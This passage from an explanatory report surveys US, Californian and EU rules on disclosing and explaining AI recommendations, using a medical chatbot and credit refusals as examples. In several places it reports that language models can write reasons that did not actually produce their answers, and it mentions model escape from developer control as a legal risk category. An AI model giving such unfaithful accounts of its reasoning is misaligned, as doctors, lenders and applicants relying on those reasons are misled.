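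The requirement stands until its removal takes effect on 28 December 2026. The US Government Accountability Office's review, *Department of Health and Human Services*, gives that date for the whole rule except three instructions, which take effect on 1 January 2027. The change to decision support isn't one of the January items in ASTP/ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart*, and Nonalgorithmic gives 28 December for the removal.

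After that, a hospital can still ask for the same facts in its purchase contract, and again with every model update, as Nonalgorithmic recommends. A large hospital group can probably insist on this, but a rural clinic with only one possible supplier may have to accept whatever that supplier discloses.

### The FDA's condition that a doctor can review the basis

The FDA doesn't regulate all of the software that ONC is leaving to it. In 2016, Congress excluded some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance issued in January, explains how the agency interprets this exclusion. Software qualifies only if it meets all four conditions:

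1. It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from devices such as heart monitors.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It enables the professional to independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that the professional doesn't rely primarily on them.

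The FDA's guidance isn't binding, but the four conditions come from the statute. In the 2022 version, the FDA recommended describing the software's logic, data and validation in plain language. It also recommended showing the professional the relevant facts about the patient and noting any that were missing.

The January 2026 version relaxed the FDA's position on software that gives one recommendation instead of a list of options. The agency doesn't intend to enforce its device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. A list can be riskier than a single recommendation. In the trial by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists followed wrong advice much more often when GPT-4 gave them five ranked diagnoses than when it gave them one.

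The word "basis" is hard to apply to a language model because it could mean two things. One is the medical grounds for the recommendation. Suppose a doctor's AI assistant recommends an ultrasound of the woman's leg, citing the swelling and the flight, and quotes a guideline. The doctor can examine the leg, ask about the flight, read the guideline and reach her own conclusion. On this reading, the software could meet the condition even if the sister's guess had produced the recommendation, because the doctor can judge the medical grounds without knowing what led the model to its answer.

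The basis could also mean whatever led the software to make the recommendation. A traditional program that adds up points for risk factors can show this exactly, so the two readings are equivalent for it. A language model can write medical grounds that had no effect on its answer, as the removal and planted-hint tests show, so on this reading its own explanation wouldn't be enough.

The statute's stated aim of keeping professionals from relying primarily on the software favours the medical grounds. If the doctor reassesses the case, she is protected whether or not the explanation is faithful. But a busy doctor may check only the facts listed in the explanation. If it leaves out a recent knee operation that affected the recommendation, she won't know that she has reviewed only part of the basis for it.

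To satisfy both readings, a developer would need several kinds of evidence, some of it from tests that aren't specified in the statute. The software could show which facts about the patient it received and which were missing, and quote a current guideline beside each medical statement. The developer could publish results from removal and planted-hint tests on similar cases, so that doctors would know how much the stated reasons usually leave out. It could also run a trial in which some of the advice was wrong, to find out whether doctors who could review the basis for the advice did so.

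### Why the exemption doesn't cover advice to patients

The third condition limits the exemption to recommendations for health professionals. The FDA therefore continues to apply its other digital health policies to patient and caregiver software that meets the definition of a device. This makes sense because the fourth condition depends on the reader being able to judge the basis for a recommendation. The woman can read that swelling on one side suggests a clot, but she can't be expected to know how likely a clot is without that swelling.

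A chatbot that doesn't qualify for the exemption is a medical device only if it also meets the general definition, which depends largely on whether its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. OpenAI's statement that ChatGPT isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment therefore matters legally as well as to users. But it may not settle the question, because the FDA can also consider how a company promotes its product.

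A tool that gives a doctor a recommendation can stay outside device regulation only if it lets the doctor review the basis for that recommendation. A general chatbot that gives a patient the same recommendation may stay outside device regulation without meeting that condition, even though the patient is less able to check the advice.

### California's reports on frontier models

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to publish transparency reports. It covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. When they release a new model or substantially change an existing one, they must publish its release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions on use, along with a way to contact them.

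Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risks and disclose how involved outside evaluators were. The law defines these risks narrowly. They include a model contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, by helping someone build a biological weapon or by escaping its developer's control.

A chatbot that often missed clots could harm many more people than that over a year, one at a time, but the definition concerns single incidents. The developer could therefore comply without reporting how often the model misjudges how urgently people need medical care. The HealthBench results in OpenAI's system cards go beyond what this law requires.

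### The European Union's documentation duties

The EU AI Act requires more, but much of it doesn't apply yet. In 2026, the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems by 12 or 16 months, depending on the kind of system.

| Provision | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Documentation of general-purpose models (Article 53) | 2 August 2025, or 2 August 2027 for models already on the market by then |
| Telling people that they are dealing with AI (Article 50) | 2 August 2026 |
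| Instructions for high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as credit scoring and emergency triage (Article 13) | 2 December 2027, postponed from 2 August 2026 |
| Instructions for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices (Article 13) | 2 August 2028, postponed from 2 August 2027 |

A general-purpose model, such as the one behind a chatbot, can perform many kinds of task. Its developer must keep technical documentation for regulators, give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits, and publish a summary of the training content. A European company that builds a health assistant on someone else's model can therefore expect more information about the model than the assistant's users will get.

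High-risk systems must come with instructions for the organizations that use them. The instructions cover the system's intended purpose, accuracy, known risks and human oversight, and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups of people. This list overlaps heavily with the 31 attributes that the US is dropping.

Article 13 requires a little more about explanations than the attributes do. The instructions must describe, "where applicable", the system's technical ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output. "Where applicable" leaves much the same gap as "when available" in the medical device regulators' definition of transparency. A developer could presumably state that the system writes reasons for each answer, without testing whether the reasons are faithful.

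The woman's chatbot might fall outside these high-risk rules. Emergency patient triage is on the Act's list, but classification depends on the purpose the developer declares in its instructions, advertising and documentation. A general chatbot that its maker doesn't offer for triage may not be classified as high-risk, even if millions of people use it for that.

### Explaining a decision about one person

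Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when an organization bases a decision about them on a listed high-risk system. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organization must explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right depends on the postponed rules about which systems are high-risk, so in practice it probably begins on 2 December 2027.

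If a hospital's triage system put the woman at the back of the queue, she would have the right to ask the hospital why. She can't use this right when a chatbot tells her to rest at home, because the law treats the chatbot's answer as information and the decision as her own.

The hospital might also answer her without revealing the model's reasons. It could say that the system suggests a priority, that a nurse confirms it, and that her normal breathing counted in favour of waiting. The first two statements describe the procedure. The third explains the output, and the Act doesn't specify how the hospital should check whether it is true.

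The EU's data protection law comes closer to requiring a faithful explanation. A mobile phone company refused an Austrian customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a person in this position can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. An algorithm's formula alone would not be enough, because few people could understand it. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how far the result would have changed if their personal data had been different. This resembles the version of the removal test that replaces a fact instead of deleting it.

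California's new rules on automated decisions begin on 1 January 2027. According to the law firm Baker Botts, the main requirements are that businesses using the technology for significant decisions assess the risks, notify consumers beforehand and let them opt out. Consumers can also ask how the system's logic produced the outcome in their case. Like the European rules, these cover decisions about people, so they don't apply to a chatbot that only gives advice.

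### Reasons for refusing credit

US lenders have had to give applicants reasons for refusals since long before language models existed. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B, a lender generally has to notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If the lender refuses, the notice must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. Stating only that the applicant failed to reach the required score isn't enough.

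The official commentary on the regulation requires the reasons to describe accurately the factors that the lender considered, so they must be faithful even when they seem implausible. If the age of an applicant's car was a principal reason, the lender has to disclose that, even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan.

The commentary also describes how to find the reasons in a points system. One method compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed. Suppose a lender requires 200 points:

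| Factor | Applicant's points | Average for people who just passed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 55 | 60 | 5 |
| Time in current job | 20 | 70 | 50 |
| Existing debts | 60 | 75 | 15 |
| Total | 135 | 205 | 70 |

The main reason is the short time in the job, followed by the debts. Because the program adds up the points, these shortfalls account for the whole difference between 135 and 205. The lender may use another method if it produces substantially similar results.

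A language model that reads bank statements and recommends a refusal has no such table. If the lender asks why, the model may write "short employment history" because lenders often give that reason. The lender could then unknowingly send the applicant a false reason. To check the reason, the lender would have to change the length of employment in the application, run the model repeatedly and see whether the recommendation changed, with the same controls and allowance for redundant facts as in a medical removal test.

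Regulation B therefore requires faithful explanations, but neither it nor the EU court's ruling prescribes a test of faithfulness for language models. None of the other rules described here requires a developer to show that a model's stated reasons are the ones that produced its output. Regulation B also places the duty to give accurate reasons on the lender. If a chatbot advises someone not to apply for a loan, no lender has refused anything, so the person has no right under Regulation B to the reasons behind the advice.
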